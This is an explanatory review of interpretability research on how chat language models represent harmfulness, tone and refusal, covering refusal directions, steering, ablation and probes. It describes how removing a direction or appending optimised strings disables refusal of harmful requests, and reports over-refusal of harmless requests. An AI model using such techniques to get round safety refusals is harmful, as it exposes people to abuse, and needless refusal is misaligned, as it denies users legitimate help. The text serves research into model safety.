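# Whether Language Models Represent Harmfulness Separately from Tone and Refusal

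## Harm, tone and refusal, and how they are looked for inside a model

Companies train chat assistants built on large language models to decline some requests. Three properties of an exchange matter when a model declines. Harmfulness is how much damage would result from fulfilling the request, however it is worded. Tone is the manner of the text, such as polite or rude, formal or playful, clean or profane. Refusal is the model's declining to do what the user asked, which is different from judging the request harmful. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained network computes its output, have begun to investigate whether models represent these properties separately in their internal numbers.

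In the exchanges themselves they come apart easily. The table below gives an invented example of every combination.

| Request | The model answers | The model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, polite | "Would you kindly draft a letter asking a pensioner for her bank PIN?" The model drafts it. | "Could you please help me talk an elderly neighbour out of her savings?" The model declines. |
| Harmful, rude | "Write me a fake doctor's note, you useless machine." The model writes one. | "Get me into my ex's email and spare me the damn lecture." The model declines. |
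| Harmless, polite | "Could you please suggest a soup for a cold evening?" The model gives a recipe. | "Could you please tell me how to kill a Python process?" The model declines, though this only means stopping a program. |
| Harmless, rude | "Fix this goddamn spreadsheet." The model fixes it. | "How the hell do I kill these bloody weeds?" The model declines. |

A well-trained model would refuse the harmful requests, answer the harmless ones and ignore the tone, so half of these cells are errors. Refusing a harmless request is called over-refusal. When a model answers a harmful request, it may not have represented the harm, or it may have represented the harm without this leading to a refusal. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of requests disguised by encodings, points out that refusal rates cannot distinguish these two faults, even though a missing representation calls for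 more or better safety data and an unused one calls for repairing its link to refusal. The practical reason for looking inside the model is to find out which fix it needs.

In linguistics, politeness concerns the relation between speaker and hearer. The sociologist Erving Goffman called the self-image that people claim in company their "face". Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson later divided it into positive face, the wish to have that image valued, and negative face, the wish to act free from imposition (Li, Wang and colleagues, *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, 2026). A request imposes on the hearer, so the speaker may state it directly or soften it by affirming the hearer, making the imposition seem small, or hinting. According to *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026), the choice depends on the power and distance between the two people and on the size of the request. Politeness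 does not change what later happens to a third party, and the pensioner loses her savings however politely the letter-writer asked for help. The theory even gives some reason to expect more courtesy with a bigger favour, which might include a criminal one. Norms of politeness also differ between cultures, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that systems trained mainly on English tend to default to Anglophone norms, so any score for politeness reflects a cultural standard.

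### Why ordinary test data cannot separate them

Four sets of prompts recur in this research.

- AdvBench holds 520 harmful instructions. It has no harmless ones, so *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) had ChatGPT write an equal number.
- Alpaca holds ordinary instructions, such as a request for three health benefits of yoga. Its original purpose was to train models to follow instructions.
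- XSTest, by Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, holds 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and 200 harmful counterparts that differ by small edits ("kill a person" for "kill a Python process").
- OR-Bench, by Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, measures over-refusal with 80,000 prompts judged harmless, about 1,000 of them especially hard, and adds 600 toxic ones as a check.

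A common design takes harmful prompts from AdvBench and similar sets and harmless prompts from Alpaca. With these prompts, the labels "harmful" and "refused" nearly coincide. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that three open chat models refused between 96% and 100% of AdvBench. Cui and colleagues note that harmless prompts sampled at random from standard datasets yield very few refusals. If a model refuses 98 of 100 harmful prompts and none of 100 harmless ones, the two labels agree on 198 of the 200 prompts. Anything inside the model that tracks one label on these data will therefore track the other almost as well.

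Wording tends to vary with both harmfulness and refusal. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained a naive Bayes classifier, which does little more than count words and short phrases, to tell harmful prompt sets from harmless ones. It scored between 84% and 100%, and above 95% for most pairs of sets, without access to a language model's internals. Word counts reflect topic and vocabulary more than courtesy, so this result doesn't measure tone directly. But any difference in tone between two such sets is confounded with the difference in harm.

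XSTest was an attempt to fill one of the empty cells. Its prompts contain surface cues, which are words, phrases or formats that often accompany harmful requests but do not make a request harmful. In 2023, Meta's original Llama 2 chat model fully refused 38% of the harmless prompts, but the recent models in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) fully refused only 0.4% to 2.8%, which leaves few refusals to study. None of XSTest's ten prompt types varies courtesy, so the set would provide little evidence about tone even if models refused every prompt.

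Refusals are harder to count than they seem. Many studies, including Zhao and colleagues', search the reply for a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry". *Door-in-the-Face Requests* compared this method with judged readings of the replies. Phrase-matching put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8%, compared with 20.9% under the judge, because the model often apologizes and then answers anyway. For Claude Opus 5, phrase-matching undercounted refusals (7.0% against 11.5%). On the hard part of OR-Bench, an outside classifier blocked 17.4% of the prompts sent to Opus 5, and the model itself refused only another 6.2%. Nearly three quarters of the apparent over-refusal therefore came from the classifier, and studying the model's internals could not explain that share.

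### Tokens, layers and the chat template

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers. At every layer the model adds two things to a token's list: the output of attention, which draws on that token and the ones before it, and the output of a small network (an MLP) that transforms the one list by itself. If $h_t^l$ is the list for token $t$ at layer $l$, then

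$$h_t^l = h_t^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^l + \mathrm{MLP}^l.$$

The list of numbers for one token at one layer is called an activation, or hidden state. It has a few thousand entries in the mid-sized open models that most of these studies use. The model uses the last token's activation at the final layer to compute a probability for every possible next token.

Chat software wraps every request in a chat template before passing it to the model. The template is a fixed set of special tokens that mark where the user's turn begins and ends and where the assistant's turn starts. Llama 2's template, for instance, puts an opening marker before the request and a closing marker after it.

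Zhao and colleagues look for a harmfulness direction at the end of instruction, which is the last token of the user's request, and for refusal at the start of reply, which is the last template token before the answer. Because tokens can't attend to later ones, the end of instruction is the first position whose activation can reflect the whole request. The model computes the first word of its answer at the start of reply. The activation there can also reflect the whole request, and only template tokens lie between the two positions.

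### Directions and steering

A direction is a vector in activation space along which some property is thought to vary. The usual way to find one is the difference in means: run the model on two sets of texts, average the activations of each set at a chosen token and layer, and subtract. For a set $H$ of harmful requests and a set $B$ of harmless ones,

$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} h(x) \; - \; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h(x).$$

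A toy example shows the method and its weakness. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, the first rising with harmfulness and the second with readiness to refuse. In a real model, nobody knows this in advance. Two harmful requests that the model refuses have activations $(4, 3)$ and $(6, 5)$, with mean $(5, 4)$. Two harmless requests that it answers have $(0, 1)$ and $(2, 1)$, with mean $(1, 1)$. The difference between the means is $(4, 3)$, which mixes harmfulness and refusal. Suppose we also have harmful requests that the model answered, with mean $(5, 1)$. Subtracting the harmless mean from this one gives $(4, 0)$, which is harmfulness alone. Subtracting this mean from that of the refused harmful requests gives $(0, 3)$, which is refusal alone. Ordinary data lack harmful requests that the model answered, so they don't allow these cleaner subtractions.

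Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, computed such a difference from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at every layer and at every template token after the request. They then selected the candidate vector that best switched refusal on and off in another set of prompts. The vector is called the refusal direction because they selected it for its effect on refusal, although they computed it by contrasting harmful with harmless instructions.

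Switching a property on and off in this way is called steering. The researcher adds a direction to activations while the model runs, or removes it, and watches what changes. Addition replaces $h$ with $h + r$. Removal subtracts whatever part of the activation lies along the direction:

$$h' = h - \hat{r}\,\hat{r}^{\top} h,$$

where $\hat{r}$ is $r$ scaled to length one. In the toy case, adding $(4, 3)$ to a harmless request at $(1, 1)$ moves it to $(5, 4)$, right where the refused harmful requests sit. If the model then refuses, the experimenter cannot tell whether the first number or the second was responsible. Removal has the same problem, since taking the mixed direction out of $(5, 4)$ leaves $(-0.12, 0.16)$ and wipes out nearly all of both.

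### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to test what can be read from them. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and classifies the request as harmful if the total passes a threshold. Researchers keep probes simple because, as *Pareto Probing* (2020) explains, a complex classifier might learn the task itself, and its accuracy would then be weak evidence about the model. Keeping the probe simple doesn't solve the problem of confounded data, though. In the toy case, a probe can sort the four original requests perfectly with either of two tests, checking whether the first number exceeds 3 or whether the second exceeds 2.

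A sparse autoencoder starts without labels. It is a second network, trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few active features out of a large stock,

$$h \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is the fixed direction of feature $i$ and $f_i$ says how strongly that feature is active. Researchers interpret the features one by one, typically from the texts that activate them most, so a label such as "violent request" is somebody's reading and may be wrong. The rewriting loses something as well. For the layer of Google's Gemma-2-9B that they studied, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, report an average cosine of 0.89 between the rebuilt activations and the originals, where 1 would mean the same direction. Nor is it clear that the extra machinery pays off for reading properties: *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) cites evaluations in which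 sparse-autoencoder features did not consistently beat simple linear methods.

### Four senses of "represented separately"

When a paper reports that a model represents harmfulness separately from tone or refusal, it may mean any of the following.

- *Decodable*: a probe can read one property while the researcher holds the other fixed. It can, say, tell harmful from harmless among requests that the model refused.
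- *Distinct*: the directions for the two properties differ. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. In the toy case pure harmfulness and pure refusal have cosine 0, while the mixed direction has cosine 0.8 with pure harmfulness.
- *Dissociable*: changing one property leaves the other as it was.
- *Used*: the decision to refuse depends on the property, so that changing the property alone changes whether the model refuses.

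Saying what a refusal is based on requires establishing the last of these four senses. The other three are easier to establish, but none of them guarantees the fourth. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes this gap as one between what a model understands and what its refusal decision uses.

A model may not use information that can be decoded from it, even if the model is very small. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) describes a small model with two output scores. The second score determines the right answer exactly, but the model gives the same answer every time. Similarly, a chatbot could answer every request even though one of its internal numbers tracked harm perfectly. A probe would find that number, but it would never lead the chatbot to refuse.

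Trained networks show the effect too. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes still recovered tense from the networks' sentence representations with 78% to 83% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, and did about as well as on networks trained on mixed tenses. Much of the information came from the pretrained word representations that the networks started from, since accuracy fell to between 60% and 63% when they started from random ones. These were small networks of an older design, and the property was grammatical. But a chat model also inherits a great deal from pretraining, so probes can probably recover many properties from it that play no part in refusal.

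Distinct directions are weaker evidence of separate representations than they may seem, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost at right angles. Reblitz-Richardson puts the chance cosine at 0.012 for OLMo-3-7B, an open model from Ai2. At the template token where he locates the decision, however, activations vary along only about 15 effective dimensions, and chance pairs can reach a cosine of about 0.4. A cosine of 0.10 is therefore well above chance for the full space but well below what chance can produce at that token. He also argues that the low dimensionality at that position already favours a right angle between moral content and the decision, so finding one is not surprising.

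In one multilingual model, the representation of harm is both decodable and distinct from refusal. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that the direction for harm was nearly the same across the Indian languages tested (cosine 0.95) and close to the English one (0.90). It was also nearly at right angles to the change in activations that accompanies refusal, with a cosine of at most 0.10 at every layer. Yet the model's refusals were uneven across languages. Harm may well feed into refusal in this model, but neither the probe nor the angle shows whether it does, or how much.

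Evidence that two properties are dissociable depends on which one the experimenter changes. If steering stops a model from refusing but the model still registers harm, its reading of harm does not depend on refusal. Refusal may still depend on the reading of harm. Steering the other property and checking whether refusal changes is more informative. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) steered models to be more sycophantic, that is, more inclined to please the user, and found little corresponding change in their refusals. This shows that sycophancy and refusal are dissociable in that setting, and is evidence against the models using sycophancy in direct refusals.

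To test whether a model uses a property, one has to intervene on that property and watch the model's behaviour. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) proposed erasing the property from the representation and measuring how the model's predictions change. Tiwari and colleagues applied a finer version of this test to a published truth probe, in a Gemma-2-9B model instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They ranked sparse-autoencoder features by their closeness to the probe's weights, and again by how strongly the model's answer responded to them. Only about 12% of the top features appeared in both rankings. Removing those shared features flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The gap narrowed when the researchers repeated the test on five resamples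 of the data (10.5% against 5.9%). These figures come from one truth probe in one model, but in that case most of the features the probe weighted most heavily were not the ones that drove the output.

A failed intervention is weaker evidence than a successful one. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) explains that a layer can hold information in a form that adding a simple vector is unlikely to affect, so an unchanged refusal rate may only mean that the researcher used the wrong kind of intervention or the wrong layer. A model can also rely on a representation only in part. *Mood Matters* (2026) reports that the internal representation of harmful intent stays stable when the same request changes grammatical form, while refusal shifts, with conditional phrasing getting past it most often. Refusal in such a model may depend on both harm and phrasing.

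## Steering refusal: one direction or several

### A switch for refusal

Most later work on how models refuse starts from the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues published in 2024. They found one in all 13 open chat models they tested, which came from five families and had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. They rejected candidate vectors whose removal noticeably changed the model's behaviour on harmless prompts, and any from the last fifth of the layers. A vector from those layers might work just by blocking the word "I", which begins many refusals, and they wanted one less directly tied to the choice of words.

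Adding the vector made the models refuse harmless requests from Alpaca. Asked for three health benefits of yoga, the steered Gemma 7B declined because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". Removing the direction largely stopped models from refusing a set of harmful requests, nearly all of which they had refused before. After the removal, the largest model of each family stayed within 1.5 points of its original score on three general tests of knowledge and reasoning. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points, perhaps because its questions about conspiracies and stereotypes resemble requests that models normally refuse.

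The vector may not be the model's representation of harmfulness, even though it came from subtracting harmless prompts from harmful ones and a model steered with it called yoga dangerous. Arditi and colleagues described "refusal direction" as a functional label, and allowed that the vector might stand for "harm" or "danger" or have no simple meaning. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) were less careful in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, where they call the same kind of vector a refusal direction in most places and "the extracted harmfulness direction" in one.

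Their contrast can't show whether the direction represents harmfulness or refusal, because in effect it compares refused harmful prompts with answered harmless ones. The result is a mixed direction, like $(4, 3)$ in the toy example. From the prompts used to choose and test the vector, the researchers even discarded harmful ones that the model would probably answer and harmless ones that it would probably refuse. The yoga reply doesn't do much to separate the two either, because a model that has started to refuse has to finish the sentence, and chat models have probably been trained on many refusals that go on to mention danger.

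One observation in the same paper counts against the harmfulness reading. Arditi and colleagues appended a string of text to harmful requests that stops Qwen 1.8B from refusing them. With the string added, the model's activations expressed the refusal direction about as weakly as they do for harmless requests. Earlier work by Zou and colleagues had found that such strings barely alter a model's representation of harmfulness. If both findings hold, the refusal and harmfulness directions cannot be the same, because the strings suppress the first while barely changing the second. This is only weak evidence, since the 2024 result comes from a single string in one small model and the two groups studied different models.

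### Cones, and what independence means

A direction found by subtracting averages (the difference in means) need not be the only one that controls refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues started from a random vector and adjusted it by gradient descent towards three goals: adding it should cause refusal, removing it should prevent refusal, and removing it should leave answers to harmless prompts unchanged. The resulting vectors controlled refusal about as well as the difference-in-means vectors, and removing them lowered TruthfulQA scores less. The drop for Gemma 2 2B was 4.4 points, compared with 8.0 for the difference-in-means vector, and across seven models the drop was about 40% smaller. So the difference in means seems to include something that isn't needed to control refusal.

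The researchers then looked for whole regions of such directions. They optimised several vectors $b_1, \dots, b_n$ at right angles to one another and required every mixture of them with non-negative weights to control refusal as well:

$$\{\lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \dots + \lambda_n b_n \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\}, \quad \text{leaving out the zero vector.}$$

This set of directions is a cone. For example, the cone formed by a vector pointing east and another pointing north contains every direction from east round to north. It excludes west, which would require a negative weight and so push against refusal. The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They tested each cone by sampling 256 random directions from it. The weakest directions became less effective at steering refusal as the number of dimensions rose. This decline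 was smaller in the larger Qwen models, possibly because their activation vectors have more dimensions and so more room for refusal directions. This evidence suggests that the refusal direction identified in 2024 is one of infinitely many that can steer refusal.

All these directions might still act on a single mechanism, even if they are at right angles, because later layers compute new values from earlier ones. For example, a later layer might copy an activation's first number into its second. These numbers are components along directions at right angles, but setting the first to zero in an early layer would also make the second zero after the copy. Wollschläger and colleagues found this kind of dependence between the subtracted direction and a refusal direction at exact right angles to it. Removing either one weakened the other in later layers.

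They therefore proposed a stricter test, which they call representational independence. Two directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ pass if removing one never changes how strongly the activations express the other:

$$\cos(x^{(l)}, \lambda) = \cos(x^{(l)}_{-\mu}, \lambda) \quad \text{and} \quad \cos(x^{(l)}, \mu) = \cos(x^{(l)}_{-\lambda}, \mu) \quad \text{for every layer } l,$$

where $x^{(l)}_{-\mu}$ is the activation at layer $l$ after the removal of $\mu$. By adding this condition as a penalty during optimisation, they found several directions that came close to satisfying it. Each new one had a weaker effect than those before it, but still far more than a random vector. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several together suppressed refusal more than removing one, whereas combining subtracted vectors from different layers brought no gain. That is decent evidence that the independent directions do different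 things.

It remains unclear what each direction represents. Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that the directions "correspond to distinct underlying concepts", but they did not interpret them individually. They also optimised every direction on the same target replies, which they had generated by steering with the subtracted vector, and they list this as a limitation. A direction for harmfulness, for readiness to refuse, or for starting a sentence with "I cannot" would meet their criteria as long as adding it led to refusal.

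### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests that have nothing to do with harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate difference in means for each of 11 kinds of refusal. Six concern safety or policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Four cover requests that are incomplete, have no determinate answer, need an ability the model lacks, or treat the model as a person. The eleventh, drawn from XSTest, is meant to capture over-refusal, although its refused examples are XSTest's harmful prompts. The models were the chat versions of Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B.

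In Gemma, the typical cosine between two of these directions was 0.4 to 0.6. The highest was 0.92, between hate speech and crime, and the lowest was slightly below zero, between incomplete requests and the XSTest set. Sampling noise does not explain the differences, since directions computed from fresh prompts of the same kind agreed with a cosine of about 0.97 or more. Subject matter does not easily explain them either. The researchers labelled every prompt by topic and found that politics and law, for example, appeared in all 11 kinds. The directions formed two clusters, one for safety and policy and one for the other four grounds.

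Steering made these differences hard to see. The test set had 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each. When the researchers steered Gemma strongly along any of the 11 directions, it refused 92–100% of the harmful prompts and 93–100% of the harmless ones. The other two models behaved similarly, except that the direction for incomplete requests had a much weaker effect in Llama and almost none in Qwen. Joad and colleagues compare steering to a single control knob that raises refusal and over-refusal together, whichever direction is used.

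Steering directions can't differ much in their effect on refusal when a model refuses nearly everything, and their effects look less uniform at lower strengths. At 60% of full strength, the hate-speech direction already made Gemma refuse every harmless prompt, while the direction for incomplete requests made it refuse 47%. The researchers acknowledge that the curves "remain distinguishable at moderate strength", with the safety directions saturating sooner.

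Removing a direction separated the kinds of refusal more clearly. After the researchers removed a direction derived from safety refusals, Gemma refused at most 6% of the prompts in the four categories drawn from SorryBench, a benchmark of unsafe requests. It still refused between 34% and 45% of the prompts in the four categories without a safety ground. Gemma had originally refused all of these prompts, so the safety direction accounts for only part of those refusals. The other two models mostly refused between 30% and 50% of prompts in the same categories, though some rates were lower. Those figures are harder to interpret because the researchers had chosen prompts that Gemma refused. Llama also still refused 43% of one set of safety prompts, so removing the direction did not fully separate safety refusals from the others.

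The paper also reports that removing a direction computed from one kind of refusal often fails to remove the others, but this is weaker evidence for separate mechanisms than it seems. In Gemma, removing the ordinary direction computed from the WildGuardMix dataset eliminated under 2% of refusals on a mixed test set, while removing a direction computed from a different selection of prompts in the same dataset eliminated 76%. If the choice of prompts within one dataset matters that much, we may learn little about the model from poor transfer between datasets.

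Joad and colleagues also had harmful requests that the model answered and harmless requests that it refused, the two cells that the 2024 contrast leaves empty. They could therefore make the toy example's cleaner subtractions in a real model, Gemma, isolating refusal among harmful requests, as before, or among harmless ones. In the toy case, both should give the same direction, and its cosine with the mixed direction should be 0.6. The table shows their measurements.

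| Directions compared | Toy example | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal among harmful requests, and the mixed direction | 0.6 | 0.47 |
| Refusal among harmless requests, and the mixed direction | 0.6 | 0.10 |
| Refusal among harmful requests, and refusal among harmless ones | 1 | 0.28 |

For harmful requests, the toy example is roughly right, and the mixed direction contains a good deal of refusal. Refusals of harmless requests barely show up in it. This suggests that over-refusal in Gemma doesn't come from placing harmless requests at the harmful end of the usual direction. The researchers conclude that the usual direction is specific to the contrast between harmful and harmless prompts, not "a generic 'refusal' axis". However, the direction for refused harmless requests was unstable. One computed from 23 such prompts in XSTest had a cosine of only about 0.15 with those from the larger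 training pool, so these refusals may not have a common cause.

### Shared features and the manner of a refusal

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to explain why different directions act so similarly. For each kind of refusal, they ranked features by how much more often they were active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. Steering with the average direction of the top ten features raised refusal and over-refusal together, as before. Many features recurred across all 11 kinds of refusal, while others appeared in only one or a few, such as those for legal disclaimers or for brief replies saying the model didn't understand. The researchers describe this as a shared core with a tail of features for particular styles and domains.

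The size of the core is uncertain. Between 878 and 893 of the top 1,000 features, depending on the layer, appeared on all 11 lists. But ten of the lists use the same pool of harmless prompts as a baseline, and lists this long probably include many features that barely distinguish refused prompts from answered ones. The labels are also uncertain, because GPT-4 wrote them and its interpretations changed with the data. It linked one feature to requests with missing attachments on the combined prompts, and to malware and doxxing on prompts about crime.

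The steered models differed most in how they refused. Joad and colleagues asked them, among other things, how to steal money from an old lady. They had a language model classify the reasons the models gave for refusing 25 harmful prompts per direction. The table shows part of a reply for five of the directions, along with the most common classification in each model.

| Direction computed from | Part of a steered reply | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
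|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that treat the model as a person | "I am not capable of stealing money" | Own limits (100%) | Safety (48%) | Safety (64%) |
| Incomplete requests | "I can't understand what you're saying" | Unclear request (76%) | Unclear request (60%) | No refusal (60%) |
| Requests beyond the model's abilities | "I'm just a text-based AI" | Own limits (100%) | Unclear request (40%) | Own limits (84%) |
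| Inappropriate topics | "It is morally reprehensible and illegal" | Safety (100%) | Safety (84%) | Safety (100%) |
| Unqualified advice | "I am not a lawyer" | Safety (100%) | Safety (88%) | Safety (100%) |

The reason Gemma gives for refusing, such as lacking the ability to steal or not understanding a clear question, depends on which prompts were used to build the steering vector. The yoga refusal may likewise mention danger because its vector was built from safety prompts, so it doesn't necessarily show that the model had come to see yoga as harmful.

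A further experiment tried to change the reason for refusing while keeping the topic the same. The researchers rewrote the prompts used to compute a direction so that they invited a different kind of refusal, recomputed the direction, and used it to steer Gemma on 50 harmful prompts. When they rewrote safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities, refusals citing its own limits rose from 6 to 26. Three rewritings towards safety raised the number of refusals citing safety only from 26 to between 30 and 33, and the other two had no effect. The kind of refusal can therefore be partly changed while the topic stays fixed, though most of the evidence comes from one of the six rewritings.

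A model can also adopt the manner of a refusal without refusing. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, studied refusals that come from lack of knowledge, such as declining a question about events after the model's training data ends. In Qwen3-1.7B, he compared three refusal directions that lay 50 to 81 degrees apart. Steering the model along any of them turned most wrong answers into replies that opened like refusals, usually with "As…". Only about a third of these replies actually refused, and the rest went back to answering the question. A sparse autoencoder broke the direction down into features for the standard opening, apology, hedging and official language. This suggests that, in this small model, much of the apparent refusal direction represented the style of a refusal.

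These experiments suggest that a model's decision to refuse is partly separate from how it words the refusal. They cover only the tone of the model's reply, and mostly the reasons it gives rather than how polite it is. None of them varied how politely the user asked, so they provide no evidence on whether the tone of a request affects the decision.

### Features for harm and features for refusal

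If refusal depends on harm, the model's representation of harm should affect whatever produces the refusal. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for this link in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each of seven categories of harmful request, they took the features closest to the refusal direction at each layer and ranked them by their estimated effect on whether the reply starts with "I", as in "I cannot". They put features that appeared in all seven categories in a refusal set, which had 7 features in Gemma and 10 in Llama. They put features that appeared in only some categories in a harm set, on the hypothesis that these encode particular harmful concepts such as violence or drugs.

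The researchers then suppressed the harm set and measured the refusal set at the template tokens after the request, where refusal features are most active.

| | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in refusal features after suppressing harm features | 48% | 51% |
| Fall after suppressing random features | 5% | 19% |
| Drop in the probability of "I" after suppressing harm features | 0.71 | 0.37 |
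| Drop after suppressing random features | 0.06 | 0.04 |

The random sets were 100 times larger than the harm set, so the effect is specific to the harm features. It is also better evidence that the model uses these features than any result from steering with a single vector, because the researchers intervened on one set of features and saw another change. However, about half of the refusal features' activity remained, so something outside the harm set must also sustain it.

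Disguising a harmful request also affected the two sets of features differently. Yeo and colleagues compared harmful requests that the models failed to refuse because the phrasing looked innocent with blunt versions that the models refused. In Llama, refusal features were 40% weaker on the disguised versions, while harm features were only 10% weaker. This suggests that Llama still represented the harmful content even when it didn't refuse. In Gemma, refusal features were 73% weaker and harm features 49% weaker, so the disguise seems to have hidden some of the harmful content as well.

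The harm set may not represent harmfulness, despite its name. The sorting used only harmful requests, so a feature for the topic of drugs would land in the harm set even if it were equally active on a harmless pharmacology question. Yeo and colleagues observe that the features often correspond to the word on which they are active, such as "bomb", so these features may track wording rather than harmfulness. Their search also started close to the refusal direction, so it would miss any representation of harm that lies elsewhere. The experiment shows that features tied to particular harmful topics help drive refusal, but distinguishing harm from vocabulary would require testing harmless requests on the same topics.

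### Producing a refusal and deciding on one

A direction that produces refusal when a researcher adds it to a model's activations is not necessarily one the model normally uses in producing refusals. Similarly, pressing the test button on a smoke alarm makes it sound, and cutting the wire to the siren silences it, but neither action shows whether the sensor responds to smoke or to heat.

Kazei made Qwen3-1.7B begin its reply with a refusal opening and left its activations alone. About a third of the replies became refusals, the same share as after steering. Steering that only gets the model to write the first few words of a refusal would therefore explain the steering result, whatever normally leads the model to refuse. The cones also suggest that a direction can trigger refusal without being one the model normally uses, since they contain infinitely many such directions and the model could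 hardly use them all.

Removing the direction is more informative, because it shows that ordinary refusals depend on whatever lies along it, but it doesn't show why the model refuses. Removing a late signal that carries out the decision to refuse would stop refusals as effectively as removing the judgment of harm behind that decision. Joad and colleagues say they use their interventions to test whether directions are relevant to refusal, "rather than to establish causal mediation".

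Wollschläger and colleagues tested whether their independent directions respond to input. They optimised strings of text that weakened one of the directions in the model's activations when placed after harmful requests, and 36% of the requests then got past refusal. But ordinary requests, which aren't optimised to weaken this direction, may never vary along it in a way that affects whether the model refuses.

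The token position where a direction is taken also matters. Arditi et al. and Joad et al. took their directions from the template tokens after the request, where the model may already be preparing its reply. Joad et al. note that features driven by the request itself could appear earlier, where their analysis would miss them. Zhao et al. instead used the end of the instruction to try to change the model's representation of harmfulness without directly changing refusal.

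## Experiments that pull harmfulness and refusal apart

Zhao and colleagues made the most direct attempt to separate harmfulness from refusal, using the chat versions of Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B. They claim that these models encode harmfulness mainly at the end of the instruction and refusal mainly at the start of the reply.

### Leaving out the template

The idea came from the observation that all three models refused fewer of the harmful requests in AdvBench when the researchers left out the template tokens that normally follow a request. Without those tokens, the model begins its answer straight after the user's last word.

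| Model | Refused with the tokens | Refused without them |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 100.0% | 85.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 96.0% | 58.9% |
| Qwen2-7B | 98.0% | 81.3% |

For example, Llama-2 began a cheerful piece about magicians when the prompt asked for a tutorial on manipulating people but left out the template tokens. Zhao and colleagues infer that the models may not form their refusal signals until they process the template.

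That can only be part of the explanation, because Llama-2 and Qwen2 still refused more than four in five requests. Most of what they need to refuse must already be available at the end of the instruction. Leaving out the tokens also puts a model in an unfamiliar situation, since nothing marks the end of the user's turn, and this may explain some of the drop in refusals.

### Where the model's errors fall

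To find out what each position encodes, the researchers looked at harmful requests that a model answered and harmless requests that it refused. The models refused almost everything in AdvBench, so the researchers used SorryBench to get more answered harmful requests. The refused harmless requests came from XSTest. For instance, Llama-3 refused to explain how to "strangle options", a trading strategy.

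At each layer and position, they averaged the activations of refused harmful requests to get one centre, $\mu_{\text{harmful}}$, and those of answered harmless requests to get another, $\mu_{\text{harmless}}$. They then scored any other request by comparing its activation $h^l$ with both:

$$s^l(h^l) = \cos(h^l, \mu^l_{\text{harmful}}) - \cos(h^l, \mu^l_{\text{harmless}}).$$

If the two cosines are 0.70 and 0.62, the score is 0.08, and the request falls on the harmful side. The model's errors are useful here because each one matches one group in harmfulness and the other in outcome. For example, a harmful request that the model answered shares its harmfulness with the first group and its outcome with the second, so its score shows which similarity matters more at that token.

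At the end of instruction, answered harmful requests and refused harmless requests both grouped mainly by whether they were harmful. At the start of reply they grouped by whether the model refused them, so the answered harmful requests fell among the harmless ones and the refused harmless requests fell among the harmful ones. This grouping by refusal appeared in early layers in Llama-3 and Qwen2, but only in later layers in Llama-2. The researchers also tested neighbouring tokens, but the end of instruction was the only position where both kinds of error fell on the side that matched their harm in all three models.

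Averaging the score over all $L$ layers at the end of instruction gives a single harmfulness score for a request, which Zhao and colleagues call the model's belief of harmfulness:

$$\Delta_{\text{harmful}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left[\cos(h^l_{\text{end}}, \mu^l_{\text{harmful}}) - \cos(h^l_{\text{end}}, \mu^l_{\text{harmless}})\right].$$

A refusal score does the same at the start of the reply. In Llama-2, the harmless requests the model refused had clearly negative harmfulness scores. Many, but not all, of the harmful requests it answered had positive scores.

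The grouping at the start of the reply is not very surprising, since activations just before a model writes "I cannot" should be similar. The grouping at the end of the instruction matters more for the claim, but the harmless group included XSTest prompts that the models had answered, along with Alpaca instructions. Refused XSTest prompts may have fallen near that group partly because they resemble other XSTest prompts.

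### Steering with each direction

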